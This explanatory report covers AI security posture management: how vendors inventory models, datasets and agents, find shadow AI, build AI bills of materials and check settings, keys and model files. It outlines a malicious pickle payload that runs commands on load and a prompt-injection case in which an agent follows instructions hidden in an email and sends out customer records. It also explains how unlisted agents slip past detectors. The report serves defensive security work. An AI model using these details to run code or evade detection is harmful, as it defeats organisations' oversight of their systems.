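# AI security posture management: how companies inventory and scan their AI systems, and whether it reduces incidents

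## What AI security posture management is

AI security posture management (AI-SPM) is a class of security software that keeps a running record of the artificial intelligence a company uses, checks each item for weaknesses, and repeats the check as things change. "Posture" means the state of the defences before an attack. Onyx Security's *AI security posture management (AI-SPM)*, a glossary entry from a company that sells such a tool, lists four steps: inventory the AI, evaluate its settings and permissions against a policy, identify the risks, and prioritize the repairs. Cato Networks' *What Is AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)?*, also a seller's page, describes the security team's goal as knowing where AI is running in the business, what it can access, and which risks to fix first.

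Suppose a retailer's product team builds an assistant to answer customers' questions. The assistant uses a *model*, a program that learned its behaviour from data. The stored copy of the model is a *model file*, which in some formats can run code when somebody loads it, as a spreadsheet with macros can. The old customer emails the team used to tune the model are a *dataset*. The shop's site sends each question to a web address called a model *endpoint*. If the team also lets the model look up orders and issue refunds, choosing each step itself, the assistant is an *agent*. It may reach the refund system through an *MCP server*, a program that offers tools or data to agents through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. All of these are *AI assets*. The *inventory* records which assets exist, who owns them and what they can reach. An *AI bill of materials* (AIBOM) is a machine-readable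 list of one system's models, datasets, licences and other components.

Suppose the team never told the security department about the assistant. It is then *shadow AI*, meaning AI used without the organisation's approval. Cato Networks describes a similar scenario, in which a product team runs its own model for customer support and connects it to a live database. The tool discovers an endpoint with no owner, no approval record and far more database access than it needs. Each problem the tool reports is a *finding*. The excess access is an *exposure*, a weakness that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. The retailer has had an *incident* only if somebody uses that access to read customers' records. A company can collect thousands of findings, and even resolve most of them, without having fewer incidents.

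### From cloud settings to AI

Companies used this routine before they applied it to AI. In the early 2000s they began to run vulnerability scanners, which checked their internal machines for known flaws. The CyberWire's *Cloud Security Posture Management (CSPM) (noun)* (2023) traces cloud security posture management (CSPM) back to these scanners. CSPM applies the same idea to the settings of rented computing. For example, a customer of Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud decides who can open a storage folder, and one wrong setting can expose it to the whole internet. A CSPM tool continuously checks these settings against a list of rules and reports any violations.

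According to The CyberWire, the research firm Gartner most likely coined the name CSPM in 2019, though the original paper is behind a paywall. Rapid7's *What Is Cloud Security Posture Management (CSPM)?* (May 2019) gives an earlier name, Cloud Infrastructure Security Posture Assessment, and explains that the name changed because the tools, which had mostly produced reports, were starting to automate repairs. Rapid7, which sells a CSPM product, also quotes Gartner's claim that nearly all successful attacks on cloud services result from the customer's own misconfiguration, mismanagement and mistakes. Much of the case for CSPM rests on this claim, but Rapid7 gives no data to support it.

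Data security posture management (DSPM) followed in 2022. IBM's *What is data security posture management (DSPM)?* credits Gartner with first identifying it that year, and Security Today's *Concentric AI Included in Newly Created Data Security Posture Management Category* (2022) reported the new category that September. DSPM tools look for sensitive data, such as customers' card numbers, and identify where it is stored, who can access it and how well that storage is protected.

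Cato Networks uses the example of a single storage folder, or "bucket", to show how the three types of tool relate. A CSPM tool may report that outsiders can write to the bucket. A DSPM tool may add that the bucket contains customer data. An AI-SPM tool should add that a model trains on the bucket or retrieves answers from it, so anyone who can write there can influence what the model does.

The name AI-SPM goes back at least to 16 November 2023, when Wiz (2023), a cloud security company, announced that its product was the first cloud-native application protection platform (CNAPP) to include AI-SPM. A CNAPP combines several cloud security tools. Wiz's launch post described an inventory of AI services, in which a security team could mark each service as approved, unwanted or unreviewed. It also described built-in rules that would catch, for example, an unencrypted model endpoint or a data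 scientist's notebook with a public internet address. Wiz also extended its existing search for sensitive data to training data.

SiliconANGLE's *Wiz adds AI security to its cloud protection line* (2023), published on the day of the launch, rejected Wiz's claim to be first and named Datadog, Radiant Security, Palo Alto Networks and Orca Security among companies already extending their tools to cover AI threats. It disputed the claim about products, and nobody contested the name. Wiz claimed to be the first *CNAPP* to include AI-SPM, which leaves open whether someone had used the term before. Two of the four rivals soon adopted the same label. Orca Security (2024) was selling AI-SPM from 19 March 2024, and Palo Alto Networks made its version generally available on 6 August, when its *AI-SPM Now Generally Available* (2024) still called AI-SPM an "emerging category". Microsoft added AI posture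 management to its Defender for Cloud suite on 6 May. On Microsoft's own site, Shiran_H's *Secure your AI applications from code to runtime with Microsoft Defender* (2024) claimed that the suite was the first CNAPP to protect a company's own AI applications through their whole life cycle.

### What the label covers

Three years on, there is no agreement on what the term covers. *AI Security Posture Management* (2026), by the risk software vendor Kovrr, says the term came into use before it was defined and that its scope depends on the vendor.

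At the narrow end, Trend Micro's documentation describes AI-SPM as a pre-release tab in its cloud posture product. The tab summarises the cloud assets a customer uses to build AI services, along with their threats, misconfigurations and possible attack paths. At the broad end, Palo Alto Networks' *AI Security Posture Management* describes a product that lists models, agents and endpoints across three large clouds and connected office software. The product also traces which sensitive data each model uses, ranks badly configured endpoints by the sensitivity of that data, flags agents with too many permissions, and maps the results to rules such as the EU AI Act.

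Onyx Security, which sells a broad product, distinguishes narrow from broad products in much the same way. Narrow products scan settings against a benchmark and report when something drifts from it. Broad products combine discovery, scoring and governance (a company's rules on who may use which AI, and for what) using a single inventory. Narrow products are easier to install, but staff have to match their output with everything else by hand.

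*The SPM Treadmill*, by the analyst firm KuppingerCole, describes four different designs that share the label "AI security posture management" (AI-SPM): cloud tools that now list AI services, data security tools that now cover training data, purpose-built systems for discovering and governing AI, and products that guard AI while it runs, with "a posture dashboard bolted on". These designs address different problems and often have different buyers. Surveys that report what share of companies "have AI-SPM" are therefore hard to interpret, because one respondent may mean a tab in a cloud console and another a full register of agents and their permissions.

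Market figures do not clarify what the category is, either. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that spending on securing AI would rise from $2.8 billion in 2026 to $4.8 billion in 2027. It split the total into application security, usage control, governance platforms, gateways and a remainder, but did not list AI-SPM separately. Spending on AI-SPM falls within these segments, perhaps in the remainder, which makes up nearly half the total.

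For the question of incidents, the most important boundary is between assessing a system and blocking what it does. Suppose the retailer's agent can read customer records and send messages outside the company. An assessment tool reports that the agent has both permissions. A blocking tool acts later, stopping the message when the agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in an email and tries to send the records out. Onyx Security describes AI-SPM as "assessment rather than enforcement".

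Other sellers don't clearly separate posture management from tools that monitor or block activity as it happens. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)?* includes continuous monitoring of users' prompts and models' outputs in the definition. The company's product documentation also describes blocking data theft in progress, though it attributes the blocking to a linked tool, Data Detection and Response. A customer who buys both and then has fewer incidents cannot tell from that alone which product was responsible.

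### Old tools under a new name

Critics doubt that AI-SPM is anything new. KuppingerCole argues that every posture product connects to an environment, compares its state with a set of policies and lists what is wrong. It considers this capability valuable but says that applying it to a different kind of asset does not create a new market. It adds that CSPM has already been absorbed into larger suites, and that some companies paid for it twice, once as a separate tool and again as part of a suite. DoControl, a competing vendor, compared how several sellers describe AI-SPM and concluded that, despite the different wording, they all offer to find bad settings, fix them and watch for drift. Security chiefs whom SecurityWeek consulted about the growing family of posture tools half-jokingly proposed "Basic Security Posture Management", which begins with automating the list of what the company owns.

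The sellers' announcements lend this some support. Three of the five features in Wiz's launch post have "extending" in their titles. They apply Wiz's existing inventory, data search and attack path analysis to AI. Orca Security acknowledged when announcing its product that many of the risks facing AI models resemble those of other cloud assets.

The argument for AI security posture management (AI-SPM) is that older security tools miss important risks in AI systems. A tool that checks cloud settings treats a model file like any other stored object and doesn't check whether loading it would run code. A data tool can find customer records without detecting that someone has tuned a model on them and that the model may now repeat fragments of them in its answers. The older checks are least adequate for agents. Checking exposure and configuration is mostly enough for a cloud server, but Onyx Security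 argues that assessing an agent also requires knowing how much it can decide without a human, which tools it can call, and how much damage one action could do with its permissions. Tenable's *Don't confuse asset inventory with exposure management* says that products that merge a company's asset lists into one generally do not detect AI tools or agents themselves, and depend on another product, such as an AI-SPM tool, for that information.

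Everyone who makes this reply has something to sell, and Tenable is describing its rivals' products. Still, the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. KuppingerCole accepts that shadow AI and agent permissions are real problems, and that a posture product is only as useful as its understanding of the asset it inspects. AI-SPM adds some new checks to an old routine of listing systems, ranking problems and handing over repairs. The longer record of earlier scanning is fair evidence about that routine, but new checks, such as inspecting model files, have to be tested directly.

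### Official calls for an AI inventory

Some of the demand for these tools comes from governments, which have begun to ask for inventories of AI systems. In the United States, the federal standards agency, NIST, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations of any kind. Item 1.6 of the framework's "Govern" function calls for mechanisms to inventory AI systems, with resources that match the organisation's risk priorities. NIST says in a notice on *Govern* that it is revising this first version of the framework. Its separate cybersecurity guidance for AI is still a draft, and the agency is working through public comments.

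A memo from OMB, the White House budget office, requires federal agencies to keep updating an annual inventory of their AI use cases and to publish it at least once a year, according to the National Law Review's summary of the rules. AGORA's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, dates the memo to 3 April 2025 and records that it applies mainly to government, not to private companies. A list of use cases is also less detailed than the inventory in an AI-SPM tool. The list could describe a system only as "Answers benefit questions from the public", while the tool's inventory needs to include the model, the database behind it and the account the model uses to reach that database.

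### From a scan to a prevented incident

For scanning to prevent an incident, five things have to go right in order. With the retailer's unapproved assistant they look like this:

1. **The asset is found.** The tool has to discover that the assistant exists, although nobody registered it.
2. **The weakness is detected.** Having found the assistant, the tool has to notice that it can read the whole customer database.
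3. **Someone ranks it high enough.** The finding has to stand out from the others. Onyx Security remarks that a scan which returns four hundred unranked findings hands the hard problem back to the reader.
4. **It is fixed in time.** Somebody with authority over the database has to cut the access before an attacker uses it. KuppingerCole's comment on findings that nobody can act on is that they are "homework".
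5. **The fix blocks a real attack.** An attacker has to have been coming by that route, and must not simply take another.

*Open Security Benchmark* (Engelberg, Arenzon and Goldberg, 2026) divides posture work into similar stages: assessment, prioritisation, recommending a repair, making it, and verifying it through continued monitoring. The benchmark measures how well AI agents investigate a company's security, and so far it tests only assessment. Even the last stage stops short of the fifth link, because a repair can work even if no attacker ever tried to exploit the weakness it fixed.

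The links multiply. Take an attack that would otherwise succeed, and let each probability be conditional on the links before it:

$$P(\text{prevented}) = P(\text{found}) \times P(\text{detected}) \times P(\text{ranked}) \times P(\text{fixed in time}) \times P(\text{fix blocks it})$$

If each of the five steps worked 80% of the time (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic), together they would stop about 33% of such attacks. The tool itself would prevent fewer, because staff would have found and fixed some of those weaknesses without it. A high success rate at one step is therefore weak evidence that the product prevents attacks, and if any step almost always fails, the product will stop almost none.

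The industry's own measures mostly cover the early steps in preventing incidents. Cato Networks suggests six measures of a programme's maturity, none of which is the number of incidents. They include the share of AI assets with a named owner, the number of unapproved tools discovered each month and the time it takes to close an exposed endpoint.

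## How the tools build an inventory of models, datasets and agents

A company can rarely see all of its AI in one place. A model may run in a rented cloud account, its training data may sit in a storage folder that belongs to another team, and an agent may exist only as a file on one employee's laptop. AI-SPM tools therefore collect data from cloud providers' interfaces, code repositories, office software, registers of agent identities, web traffic logs and sensors on employees' computers. Each source misses whole categories of AI, so whether a tool finds the retailer's unapproved assistant depends largely on which sources the retailer has connected.

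### Models in cloud accounts and code

Cloud providers keep a record of what each customer runs, and software with the right permissions can read it through a programming interface (API). The *AWS reference* for AQtive Guard, a commercial AI-SPM product, lists the calls the product makes to Amazon's cloud. A setup template gives the product permission to read the account. On SageMaker, where companies run their own models, it first calls `ListEndpoints` to get the model endpoints in the account, then `DescribeEndpoint` and `DescribeEndpointConfig` for their settings and `DescribeModel` for the model behind each one. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for ready-made models, similar calls return customised and imported models, agents, and the "action groups" that define what each agent can do.

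These calls return only things that exist as items in the account. An application that sends questions to one of Bedrock's shared models may have no deployment of its own to list. Logs fill part of the gap. AQtive Guard's *Getting started with AI-SPM* says the product also analyses CloudTrail, Amazon's log of activity in an account. Palo Alto Networks' *Data sources and supported services* describes working out which models a company uses from prompt logs, which record what people and programs send to models. The customer must first set up prompt log collection.

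A developer can also download a model from Hugging Face, a popular public site for sharing models, and run it on an ordinary rented server. Calls for AI services won't return that model, so a tool has to search the server's disk. Prisma Cloud, another Palo Alto Networks product, does this on virtual machines in three large clouds. Prisma Cloud's *Risks and Importance of Tracking* lists only one supported source of models, Hugging Face, and thirteen model families, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen. A model the company designed itself would not be on that list. Alibaba Cloud's security product can discover AI components only if customers install a client or turn on a mode that works without one.

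Tools can find AI in code repositories before anyone runs it. AQtive Guard customers connect a GitHub repository, and a job inside GitHub reads the source code without executing it. The job identifies models, agents, MCP servers and the libraries they depend on, then sends the results to the inventory. For an agent, AQtive Guard's *AI-SPM inventory* shows the model it uses, the names of its tools (such as `cancel_flight`) and any filters on its inputs and outputs.

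A code scan may find code that was never put into use. If a program reads the model's name from a setting when it starts, the scan can find a call to a model without identifying which one. The scan also covers only the repositories that somebody connected. AQtive Guard labels each asset with the source that revealed it and the date of the last scan, which helps when the code and the cloud account don't match.

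### Datasets and document stores

Palo Alto Networks' *AI assets* divides AI data into training datasets, which a model learns from, and inference datasets, which it consults while answering. The retailer's old customer emails are a training dataset. If the assistant also searches the returns policy before each reply, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the policy documents are an inference dataset. Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex Cloud AI Security use cases* adds prompt logs to the data worth checking, since customers may type personal details into their questions.

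A storage folder doesn't show whether a model was trained on its contents, so the search has to start from the AI system. According to Google Cloud's documentation, its discovery service goes through the training datasets on its own AI platform and the tuning jobs, which adjust an existing model using a company's own examples. It follows each one to the storage folder or database table that holds the data, then reports the data's sensitivity level, risk level and types of sensitive information, such as email addresses or driver's licence numbers. Google Cloud's *Sensitive Data Protection release notes* date the coverage of tuning jobs to 23 February 2026. Before then, a company that had only tuned a model, as the retailer did, got no profile of its data this way.

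Classification usually relies on samples because reading every file in full would be slow and expensive. According to Microsoft's *About data security posture management*, Defender for Cloud selects storage containers that might hold sensitive information and reads up to 20 megabytes of each file it scans. In databases, it selects certain tables and samples between 300 and 1,024 rows. It then compares the samples with known information types. Microsoft warns that the process might not detect all types.

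How much a sample misses depends on how the sensitive data is spread. If a fraction $p$ of rows contains a card number, and the tool draws $n$ rows at random, the chance that it draws at least one of them is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Sampling is certain to catch a table with a card number in every row. But if only one email in 10,000 contains a card number, a sample of 1,024 emails has about a 10% chance of including one. Training data for a customer-service model tends to resemble the emails more than the table.

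The tool must also link the data to the models that use it. For a tuning job, the job's record points to the data. For a document store, the link is in the settings of the agent or endpoint. Microsoft's standard record for an agent has a field for declared data sources. Rencore's software reads Microsoft's agent records, treats each source, such as a shared document site, as a separate item, and lists every agent that reads from it. A security team can then find which agents would be affected if somebody tampered with a folder of customer records.

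All these links depend on what somebody configured. If an engineer copies the emails to a laptop and tunes a model there, no job record connects the model to the emails. A script that opens a database with a stored password doesn't declare a data source either.

### Agents on company platforms

Agents built inside office software are the easiest to find, because the platform's provider already holds their settings. For example, companies can build custom agents in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Once an administrator with the right licences connects it to Microsoft's security software, the software finds every custom agent in the company's Copilot Studio account. This method misses agents that employees build on another provider's site with a personal login, because the company's account has no record of them.

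Some tools keep a register of agent identities, which are accounts that agents can have for signing in to other systems. Microsoft's identity service, Entra, lets administrators view these accounts and manage their permissions. Entra shows only agents that have an Entra identity. Microsoft's Agent 365 registry also includes agents without one, and the company describes it as an inventory of all the agents in an organisation.

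Whether a registry lists all of a company's agents depends on how they get into it. Copilot Studio agents and those that Microsoft builds enter automatically, according to Microsoft's deployment guidance. Someone may have to add the others. Microsoft's documentation for its cloud in China says that agents appear in the registry only after someone publishes them to it. A registry is a good source for an agent's permissions but a poor way to discover shadow AI, since a team that never told the security department about its agent may not have registered it either. An agent that runs under an employee's login needs no separate account, and the systems it uses may record its actions as the employee's.

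### Web traffic

Many companies send employees' web traffic through a proxy, a server that relays each request and logs it. They can use the log to find AI services that people use without installing anything. Microsoft's *Create snapshot Cloud Discovery reports* lists what its tool requires from each entry: the date, the source and destination addresses, the amount of data sent and received, and whether the proxy allowed the request. The tool compares the destinations with a catalogue of known services. Microsoft's *Find your cloud app and calculate risk scores* says the catalogue has over 31,000 apps, with categories for generative AI, model providers and MCP servers. If someone in marketing uploads a recording to an AI transcription service, the tool can identify the service, the user and the size of the upload.

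By default, Microsoft's cloud discovery tool cannot discover an app missing from its catalogue. The catalogue contains only publicly available apps, so customers have to add internal ones by hand, as Microsoft's *Add custom apps to cloud discovery* explains. Microsoft highly recommends logging usernames but does not require it, and without them a customer may have only a machine's address to identify the user.

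Proxy logs have further limits when companies use them to find agents. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, a study of how to find unapproved agents on Windows computers, Canale and Soulis (2026) point out that a proxy log shows a connection but not the program that opened it, so an approved application and an unapproved script look the same if they call the same model provider. A laptop outside the office network bypasses the proxy unless it runs the proxy's client software, and a model that runs on the laptop itself generates no outside traffic.

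### Sensors on employees' computers

Software on the computer itself can fill some of these gaps. Security teams call such computers "endpoints", which are different from the model endpoints described earlier. A preview version of Microsoft's sensor, Defender for Endpoint, looks for AI agents on Windows machines. Microsoft's list of supported agents has 23 entries, including Claude Code, ChatGPT Desktop, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. For each agent, the sensor records the version, the user and the device, when it first detected the agent, and any MCP servers it detects in the agent's configuration. It also records the agent's "auto-approve" status, which concerns whether the agent can act without asking the user first.

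An agent on a laptop generally acts with its user's rights, so the tool can estimate what the agent could reach from what the laptop's users can reach. Microsoft provides database queries that trace the links from the agent to the device it runs on, the users with credentials on that device, and the resources those users can open. The result can overstate the agent's reach, because someone may have credentials on the device without ever using the agent.

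The number of agents in an inventory also depends on how the tool counts them, so totals from different products are not directly comparable. Microsoft defines one agent as a combination of a user, a device and a type of agent. If one person runs Claude Code in fifteen project folders on the same laptop, Microsoft's inventory shows one agent, while a tool that counted running programs could report fifteen.

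Other sensors also work from lists of known products. The Hacker News' *Product Walkthrough* (2026), a promotional description of Bitdefender's tool, says the tool recognises more than 50 agents. The tool identifies which AI software is present and how it is configured, but does not read prompts or full file contents. The walkthrough also says that ordinary software inventories miss MCP servers because an MCP server is usually added as a line in a settings file, not as an installed program.

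### Six layers of evidence, nine classes of agent

Canale and Soulis wanted to find agents that are on no product list. They sort the evidence an agent can leave on a Windows computer into six layers:

1. *Identity*: the program's file name, install location and publisher's digital signature.
2. *Runtime*: the command that started the program, and the other programs it starts in turn.
3. *Network*: open connections, and the services at the other end.
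4. *Installation*: entries in the list of installed programs, editor extensions and software packages.
5. *Configuration*: settings folders, lists of MCP servers, downloaded models and the presence of access keys.
6. *History*: the traces Windows keeps of programs it has run, and the date an agent's history folder last changed.

Runtime and network evidence shows what is happening during the scan. The other four layers show what somebody has installed or used, so they can reveal an agent even when nobody is running it.

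Which layers help depends on how the agent is packaged. Canale and Soulis distinguish nine classes and mark where each is usually most visible:

| Class of agent | Examples | Layers with the strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code, OpenAI Codex CLI | All except installation |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop | All except runtime |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor, Windsurf | All except runtime |
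| Agents added to a code editor | GitHub Copilot, Cline | Network, installation, configuration |
| Programs that run models locally | Ollama, LM Studio | All six |
| Agentic browsers and extensions | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history |
| Frameworks for building agents | CrewAI, AutoGen | Network, installation |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model and runs commands | Runtime, network |
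| Supporting infrastructure | MCP servers, automated browsers | Runtime, configuration |

The classes overlap. Claude Code can run inside a code editor and start its own MCP servers, so one installation may produce evidence in three classes. Browsers have no network entry because the researchers chose to leave web traffic to the proxy. The scheme doesn't cover agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud, as one of GitHub's coding agents does, because they leave no evidence on the laptop.

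### Why a home-made script leaves almost no trace

A working agent can be a Python script of a few dozen lines. The script sends a goal to a model, runs the command the model returns, sends back the result and repeats. Because it has no installer, it doesn't appear in an inventory of installed software. The inventory shows Python itself, but a developer's machine may well have that for other reasons.

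Canale and Soulis compared such a script with Claude Code on the same workstation. Claude Code left evidence in all six layers, including its install location, an editor extension, its settings folders and a recently changed project history. The script reproduced the same behaviour but left evidence in only two layers: a connection to the model provider Anthropic and a command shell it had started. Both disappear when the script stops.

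A detector can't reliably recognise the script by its behaviour, because ordinary developer tools also run commands while connected to a remote service. A package installer, for example, downloads files and runs commands to set them up. Canale and Soulis divide what a detector can observe about a program into its behaviour, written $\beta$, and the software and outside services involved, written $\iota$. Two programs are "behavioural twins" if they have the same $\beta$ but a different $\iota$. A detector that uses only $\beta$ must give the same answer for both, so if only one twin is an agent, the detector either misses the agent or flags the harmless program.

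The argument holds for an agent and a script that behave identically, but Canale and Soulis acknowledge that real agents and scripts also differ in timing and in how much data they exchange. A detector that used those differences might do better than one that uses only connections and commands.

The researchers' own program, Agent Detector, identifies the service at the other end of a connection. Windows lists open connections by numerical address, not by service name, so Agent Detector looks the address up in the computer's temporary record of recently visited names or compares it with address ranges that providers have published for their models. It uses a catalogue of 184 entries for services that agents contact. If a program is connected to one of those services and has also started a command shell, Agent Detector reports a probable agent. In a small controlled test, this rule and the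 program's other checks found every synthetic agent in most runs.

The lookup can still miss a script, even if its author isn't trying to hide it. Many agents let users redirect requests with a single setting, for example to a relay at an unfamiliar address that forwards them to the provider. The connection then matches nothing in the catalogue, although the detector may still identify the agent from the setting itself. A script that uses a model on the same machine makes no outside connection, so the detector has to check for known local model programs instead.

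### What an AI bill of materials contains

The inventory lists a company's AI assets, while an AIBOM describes the components of one system. The idea of an AIBOM comes from the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components. When researchers discover a flaw in a component, companies can search their SBOMs to find which programs use it.

Two established SBOM formats now cover AI. CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, added fields called "modelCard" and "data" in June 2023, according to Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili (2026) in *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials*. A model card is a document that describes a model's specifications and intended uses. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, followed in April 2024 with separate "profiles", or sets of fields, for models and datasets. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025),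 who developed the SPDX version with other volunteers, write in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* that companies often prefer SPDX for tracking licences and the origin of components, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities.

The SPDX group considered 103 possible fields and kept 20 for models (five required) and 18 for datasets (six required). The model fields include the model's type, training method, measured performance, limitations, known biases and energy use. The dataset fields include size, collection and cleaning methods, intended use, and whether the data contains sensitive personal information. Older SPDX fields supply the name, version, supplier, download address and licence.

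Ten practitioners the researchers interviewed also wanted fields for configuration and deployment. The group had found these hard to capture and left them for version 3.1. An AIBOM in version 3.0 can therefore record which model the retailer's assistant uses and under what licence, but it has no dedicated field for where the assistant runs or how the team set it up. Security teams have to get those facts, which are among the most important to them, from the inventory.

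Vendors also use "AI-BOM" more narrowly. Palo Alto Networks describes its AI-BOM as a way to track AI software packages and development dependencies. Such a list helps when a package has a known flaw, but it may not cover a model's training data.

A generator can fill in part of an AIBOM automatically. For a Hugging Face model, it takes the model's name, perhaps from a code scan, and requests the site's structured data on it. It then searches the text of the model's public page for the missing fields and leaves blank any it can't fill. Licences and publishers' names are easy to copy, but biases and training methods are harder because publishers describe them in ordinary prose, if at all.

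Rajbahadur and colleagues report a field study of this process at a large multinational software company. From June to September 2024, a team of security architects, data scientists, developers and operations staff compared the SPDX fields with the company's own paperwork. For third-party models, they could fill 40% of the fields from sources such as Hugging Face's API and web pages. The AIBOM contained the information for every field in the company's ethics and legal checklists, and for 60% of the fields in the company's existing model cards.

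The 40% figure comes from one company and measures how many fields the team could fill, not how many were correct. A generator copies what the publisher wrote, including any mistakes. The remaining 60% is hard to interpret, because a blank under "known biases" may mean that nobody looked for biases, that the publisher did not disclose them, or that the generator missed the sentence describing them.

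### Merging three discoveries into one record

Suppose the retailer connects its cloud account, code repositories and identity register to the tool, and the unapproved customer-service assistant appears in all three. The tool then has three partial records of it, each under a different name. The invented example below uses a few fields from Microsoft's standard agent record, which covers owners, the model, data sources, tools and permissions.

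| Field | Cloud interface | Code repository | Identity register | Merged record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | `cs-assist-prod` | `support-helper` | `svc-support-bot` | One agent with three names |
| Owner | Not given | Engineer who last edited the code | Head of customer support | Head of customer support; engineer as contact |
| Model | Model B | Model A | Not given | Model B is running; the code is out of date |
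| Data | Not given | Old customer emails, customer database | Not given | Old customer emails, customer database |
| Tools | Order lookup, refunds | Order lookup, refunds | Not given | Order lookup, refunds |
| Permissions | Not given | Not given | Read all customer records, issue refunds | Read all customer records, issue refunds |

The hard part is confirming that the three records describe the same agent. Names are unreliable, so the tool needs an identifier that appears in more than one record. Microsoft's record includes both the ID that the original platform assigned to the agent and the ID of the agent's Entra account. If the retailer's code contains the ID assigned by the cloud platform, and the cloud settings name the account the agent signs in with, the tool can link all three records. Without such a link, the inventory would show three agents, one of them with no known owner. If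 the tool matched similar names instead, it might combine separate agents into one entry, such as the retailer's support agents for two countries.

The tool also has to reconcile conflicting records. Here the cloud interface reports Model B, but the code specifies Model A. The cloud record is better evidence of what is running now, but the Model A entry is worth keeping because the next code release might bring that model back. Microsoft stores repeated snapshots of each agent, so an investigator can look up its latest state or an earlier one.

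The cloud column has no entry for data because none of the Bedrock calls in AQtive Guard's documentation requests the document stores attached to an agent. A retailer that relied on that source alone would know that the assistant could issue refunds, but not that it used the customer database. With the merged record, the security team can compare the assistant's tools with its permissions. The assistant needs to look up only one customer's order at a time, but its account can read every customer's records.

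## How the tools check, rank and recheck what they find

Once an asset is in the inventory, the tool can check it for weaknesses. These checks range in complexity from reading one setting, which gives the same result every time, to using a language model to flag code that looks dangerous.

### Settings, software versions and exposed keys

Many companies describe their cloud systems in files, a practice called infrastructure as code, and a tool can check those files before anyone builds the system. Microsoft lists four such checks for its own AI services. One checks whether a service has a private endpoint, closed to the public internet, and another checks whether the company restricts access to the service's endpoints. The other two concern how programs sign in, and favour an identity that the cloud manages over a stored key.

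A tool can also test an endpoint from outside, as an attacker would. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source scanner from the Chinese company Tencent. The scanner sends web requests to an address and compares the replies with 107 "fingerprints" of AI software. For example, it recognises Dify, a platform for building agents, by the title of its web page or its icon. Often, identifying the software is enough to reveal a security problem, because the software has replied without the login it should require.

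The scanner then looks for the software's version and compares it with 1,443 rules about known flaws in 75 AI components. A rule might cover every version below 0.8.0. This comparison is difficult because AI projects number their releases irregularly. For example, llama.cpp, which runs models, uses build numbers such as b7824, and other projects label their current release "latest". AI-Infra-Guard treats "latest" as higher than any real version number, so a rule about old versions would not flag a server that somebody installed under that label a year ago and never updated.

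If the scanner can't determine which version of a piece of software is installed, it reports every known flaw in that software, so its findings vary in strength. Yang and colleagues sort the findings into three types. A *verified* finding means the scanner requested a sensitive page and received it. A *version-based* finding means the installed version is among those with a known flaw. An *inferred* finding means only that the software is present.

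Checks for exposed keys produce verified findings. AI-Infra-Guard requests the addresses where agent software keeps its settings, such as `/.cursor/mcp.json`, and reports a problem only if it receives a well-formed settings file. For another common type of settings file, it also requires a line that assigns a long, random-looking string to a credential. A match is strong evidence that the file is public, but it doesn't show whether the company has already cancelled the key.

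### Permissions and sensitive data

A tool needs a standard for normal access before it can report that the retailer's assistant has excessive access to customer records. It can apply a fixed rule, such as a ban on agents with administrator rights, or compare the account with similar ones. *AI Native Asset Intelligence* (Engelberg, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring system, built at the company Sola Security, that takes the second approach. The system gives a high anomaly score to an account with far broader permissions than its peers, but the researchers caution that an unusual asset is not necessarily vulnerable. The comparison can also miss excessive access when all the retailer's agents can read the whole database, because none of them is then unusual.

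Data checks combine the sensitivity of a data store with the list of models that can use it. Microsoft's tool looks for ways an attacker could reach data that a model consults while answering or that a company uses to tune it. Google Cloud's *Attack exposure scores and attack paths* describes how the company's security product can set a data store's priority automatically. By default, a store gets high priority if a search finds at least one piece of highly sensitive data in it. This rule is cautious, but it gives a folder with one card number the same priority as a table with millions.

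### Why loading a model file can run code

Pickle is the standard way to save objects in Python, the main programming language for machine learning. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object. When Python loads the file, a small interpreter called the Pickle Machine carries them out (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025, *PickleBall*). Most of its instructions are harmless, such as creating a list or a number, but others can import almost any Python function by name and call it.

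This feature has a legitimate use. Some objects need more than stored values to rebuild them, so a programmer can define a method called `__reduce__` that returns a function and its arguments. Saving the object writes both into the file, and loading the file calls the function. A model might use this to read its weights, the numbers it learned in training, from another file. An attacker can name a different function instead. In simplified form, a malicious file needs only four instructions:

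1. Import `os.system`, a function that runs operating system commands.
2. Supply the text of a command.
3. Call the function with that text.
4. Stop.

The command runs as the file loads, even if nobody queries the model, and it has the same rights as the program loading the file.

Weight-only formats avoid this by storing no instructions. The best known is safetensors, which Hugging Face created. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a file has a header of at most 100 megabytes that describes the blocks of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The format cannot name or call a function, so a loader has nothing to execute. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside security review found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, though it found some imprecision in the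 format's specification.

Safetensors is now the default on Hugging Face, but pickle remains common. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in about 45% of the site's popular repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. These figures do not show how far pickle use has fallen, because the later study left out older repositories, which people still download. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle version in the same repository, so a company has to check which file its software loads as well as which formats the repository offers.

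Safetensors protects only the weights. New model designs often need their own Python code, which the publisher puts in the same repository. When a developer loads such a model with `trust_remote_code=True`, the software downloads the publisher's Python files and runs them with the same privileges as any other local Python program, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026). A check that looks only at the format of the weights would miss this code.

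### Scanners and loaders for model files

Tools for catching malicious model files differ mainly in how they treat functions that aren't on their list. A tool with a *denylist*, which names forbidden functions, lets unlisted ones through, while a tool with an *allowlist*, which names permitted functions, flags them.

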